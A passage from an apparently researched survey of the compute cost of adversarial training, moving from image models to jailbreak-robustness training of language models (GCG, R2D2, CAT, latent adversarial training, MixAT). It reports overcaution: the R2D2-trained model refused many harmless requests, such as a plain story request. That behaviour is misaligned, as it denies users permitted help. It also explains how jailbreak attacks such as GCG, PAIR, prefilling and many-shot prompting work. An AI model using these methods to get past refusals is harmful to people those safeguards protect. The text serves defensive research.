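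| ViT-B to ViT-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.4 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L, with ImageNet-21K | ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.4 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| 3 times as many pre-training images, ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 4/255 | 2 | +2.2 | +1.4 |

The first three rows make the fairest comparison, because they share a network, a budget and a test. Extra data improved robustness twice as much as eight more steps did, for about half the computation. It also raised clean accuracy, whereas the extra steps lowered it. The advantage depends on having new images. Training for more epochs on the same images can do harm, and it reduced the robustness of Gupta and colleagues' ten-step networks by up to 4.6 points.

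Comparing the CIFAR-10 rows with the ImageNet rows is much less reliable. The budgets differ, and Wang, Li and colleagues measured robustness with PGD-20, a weaker test than the one Gowal and colleagues used. The ViT-B baseline also includes three-step fine-tuning, so its attack was already fairly strong. A larger network added roughly as many points on ImageNet as eight more steps did on CIFAR-10, but none of these studies ran ten steps on ImageNet.

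A larger network also needs more computation for every prediction, but some of that is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

More steps and more data can also reinforce each other, as they did in Gowal and colleagues' runs. The 2024 CIFAR-10 record combined ten steps with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, whereas the ImageNet record used two steps for nearly all of its training. For a team with a fixed data set and a fixed network, the eight extra steps on CIFAR-10 are still a sensible choice, because the team has few other ways to use the compute.

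## How is the attack paid for when training language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap tokens, add tokens or rewrite the request, but cannot shift a token by 2/255 as an image attack shifts a pixel. Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Adversarial training against jailbreaks has to search over discrete text, where one attack step can take hundreds of passes through the model instead of one.

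### The price of searching over tokens

The strongest training attack in this field is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Each step uses a gradient to estimate which token changes would make a harmful reply more likely, then runs the model on hundreds of candidate texts and keeps the best. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 513 forward computations and one backward computation per step, about as much work as 257 forward-backward passes.

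*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one full attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The paper's training run attacked eight prompts in each of 500 weight updates, so a full attack on every prompt would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

An attack can take gradient steps on embeddings, the vectors that the model turns tokens into before its first layer, because it can move these vectors by any small amount. The result usually corresponds to no real text, but each step takes only one pass.

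### FreeLB: using every weight gradient

Embedding attacks first became popular as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, fine-tuned language models such as BERT and RoBERTa with the following procedure:

1. Start from a small random perturbation of the embeddings.
2. Run one pass and keep both the weight gradient and the embedding gradient.
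3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, and move the perturbation a distance α along the embedding gradient, scaling it back if it exceeds the budget ε.
4. After K rounds of lines 2 and 3, update the weights once with the total.

FreeLB needs K passes per update, one fewer than PGD-K, so it takes two or three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning at the group's chosen settings. Unlike minibatch replay, it keeps the weights fixed during the attack. The model trains on the perturbations after 0 to K − 1 steps, so it never trains on the result of the last step.

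The group tuned ε, α and K for each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and chose K = 2 for four of the main tasks and K = 3 for the other four. The attacks were weak even for so few steps. The random start has a length of about 0.58ε. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, ε was 0.2 and α was 0.025, so after three steps the perturbation was at most 0.19, which is still within the budget ε.

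Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but it raised scores on these language tasks. RoBERTa's median score over five runs rose from 67.57 to 71.12 on CoLA and from 85.61% to 88.13% on RTE, a small test of logical inference. The gains on the larger data sets were below half a point. The overall GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa.

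Dropout complicates fine-tuning in a way that the image experiments mostly avoid. It switches off a random part of the network on every pass, so successive attack steps would target different networks. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same part switched off throughout each attack. Without this fix, the CoLA score rose about half as much, to 69.31. They also tried YOPO's extra updates, which recompute only the first transformer block, and shortened the steps to keep the total length equal. This scored lower than FreeLB on all three tasks tested.

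### R2D2: a pool of attacks that improves slowly

Mazeika and colleagues kept GCG but spread its computation over many updates. Their method, R2D2, applies warm starts to text, an idea they credit to "free" adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each update it draws eight, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it replaces a random fifth of the pool with fresh starts to keep the attacks varied.

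With these settings, each prompt comes up about 22 times in the 500 updates, so its attack could accumulate about 111 steps. Most accumulate far fewer, because only 13% of the original attacks reach the end of the run without being reset.

The training loss has three parts. One raises the probability of a refusal, one lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and one is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. Later methods use the same structure.

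Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for full attacks. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The model scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

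MT-Bench understates the loss of helpfulness. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused a plain request for a story but agreed when the request was worded politely. Apparently it had learned to refuse a style of sentence as well as harmful content.

### Gradient steps on embeddings and hidden states

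Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with PGD on the embeddings. Their attack takes ten signed steps towards a harmful reply and keeps each token's embedding within a Euclidean distance ε of its original position. They set ε between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding, depending on the model, and α to 0.001 or 0.0001. CAT, their main method, also trains on harmless conversations. CAPO, their other method, uses no harmless data and penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

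For the models with 7 billion weights, α was 0.0001. Their embeddings have 4,096 entries, so one signed step has a length of 0.0064, and ten steps move an embedding by at most 0.064. The limit ε was 0.05 times the average embedding length, so the attack could reach it only if that average was below about 1.3.

The table counts passes as the group does, with two passes for the refusal and harmful-reply losses on each attacked prompt. For FreeLB, it gives passes per example instead of per batch.

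| Method | Attack steps | Prompts attacked per batch | Passes without the attack | Passes with the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 2 or 3 | All | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| R2D2 | 5 (token search) | 32 of 256 | 288 | 41,408 | 144 |
| CAT | 10 | 8 of 64 | 72 | 152 | 2.1 |
| CAPO | 10 | 64 of 64 | 128 | 768 | 6 |

CAT's attack takes as many steps as the usual one on CIFAR-10, but CAT attacks only one example in eight, so it only doubles the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. It can attack so few because a chat model mainly has to resist attacks on harmful requests, while an image classifier has to resist them on every input.

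The group estimates that a full R2D2 run takes 165.6 million forward and backward computations, 708 times as many as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO. That total assumes 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would cut both ratios to a quarter of these values.

An attack can also perturb a model's hidden layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the embeddings and the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They chose hidden layers because models represent more abstract features there. The combined attack needed nine times as much computation as refusal training without an attack. Attacking the embeddings alone needed the same amount, since one backward computation gives the gradients at every layer. By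 their count, R2D2 needs over 700 times as many computations as their method. It needed only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, probably because a GPU can run GCG's candidate texts in large batches without storing anything for a backward computation.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B compared the combined attack with refusal training alone. Prefilling attacks begin the model's response with the start of a compliant answer, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

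| Measure | No extra training | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot success | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without any attack accounts for most of the drop in three of the four rows. Adding the attack steps roughly halves what remains under prefilling, reduces it by more in the other rows, and lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

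### Do gradient steps protect against attacks on real text?

Zhu and colleagues call an embedding attack strictly stronger than a text attack because it can make changes that no choice of words can. To be strictly stronger, it would also have to be able to make every change that text allows. But the budget keeps each embedding close to the original token, while a jailbreak may replace the whole sentence or add new tokens that the training attack could not perturb. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks.

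CAT mostly protects against token search. It lowered GCG's success from 70% to 5% on Gemma 2B, from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B and from 42.5% to 5% on Llama 2 7B. Rewriting attacks were harder to stop. PAIR's success stayed at 40% on Phi-3 Mini and fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral. MT-Bench scores dropped by 0.75 to 1.1 points out of ten on Phi-3, Gemma and Mistral, which is similar to or larger than the loss Mazeika and colleagues reported for R2D2.

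Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. These values imply that the correlation comes from only four models. All four were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the result is weak evidence about other models or about rewriting attacks.

*MixAT* (2025) tests the gap more thoroughly and tries to close it. It rewrites some of the harmful prompts with ready-made persuasive strategies, known as PAP, which take little computation, then runs the embedding attack from the rewritten prompt instead of the original. The budget is unchanged, but the attack explores a region closer to real jailbreaks. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 points. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The last column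 is the score on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | GCG | PAP rewriting | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
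| MixAT with added GCG attacks | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on a single attack makes a model resistant to that attack but leaves it open to others. R2D2 blocks GCG completely but lets 65% of the rewritten prompts through, while training on rewritten prompts protects against those prompts but not against GCG. MixAT combines both kinds of robustness and takes about as long to train as methods that use only embedding attacks. Adding GCG to MixAT takes eight times as much computation. It reduces the "any attack" figure from six requests to three, but also lowers the XSTest score by 17.6 points. *MixAT* concludes that the gain is too small to justify these drawbacks.

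MixAT's 0% under PAP comes partly from training on the same kind of rewriting. Results also depend heavily on who runs the tests. PAIR succeeds against the released R2D2 model on 7.5% of requests here but on 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. Against their Zephyr model trained with embedding attacks, it succeeds on 42.5% here but on 10% in their tests. The two sets of tests agree on GCG, which succeeds on 0% of requests against R2D2 and 5% against the Zephyr model. So the evidence that training with embedding attacks protects against token search is fairly consistent, but rankings under rewriting attacks vary between tests.

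### Has anyone measured the effect of K?

None of these studies trains a language model with a range of step counts, as Gowal and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. The closest is a preliminary experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained Gemma 2B with CAPO using a single attack step as large as the perturbation budget. Together with their run without an attack and their ordinary ten-step run, this gives results for three step counts. The pass counts leave out the extra computation on the original model, which CAPO uses as a reference.

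| Attack steps (K) | Passes per harmful prompt | GCG success | Change in MMLU | Change in ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 67.5% | −0.1 | +9.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5% | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 17.5% | −1.4 | −2.6 |

GCG succeeded on 70% of requests before any training. Fine-tuning without an attack barely reduced that rate, and nearly all of the reduction came with one attack step. The one-step model looks more robust than the ten-step model, but the difference is four requests out of 40. One-step training used a quarter as many passes as ten-step training, but the model lost somewhat more accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

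The result is consistent with diminishing returns but far too limited to establish them, because it covers one small model, one test attack, and no step counts between one and ten. It also leaves open whether one-step training on embeddings can collapse as it does on images, because the group did not test the one-step model with a multi-step embedding attack.

The group also varied ε, which sets the attack's strength, but the paper's main text and appendix describe opposite effects. According to the main text, a larger ε makes the model more robust and less useful. According to the appendix, MMLU accuracy rises as ε grows and GCG's loss falls almost to zero, which would mean that GCG succeeds more easily.

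Ten steps is therefore a convention carried over from images, and no one has shown that it is right for text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still justifies embedding attacks by the computation that a search for strong jailbreak prompts would take. If returns do diminish after a step or two, CAT could use fewer steps, but cutting its attack from ten steps to one would only lower its passes per batch from 152 to 80. With MixAT, changing where the attack started lowered the "any attack" figure by 55 points compared with CAT, for about the same training time.
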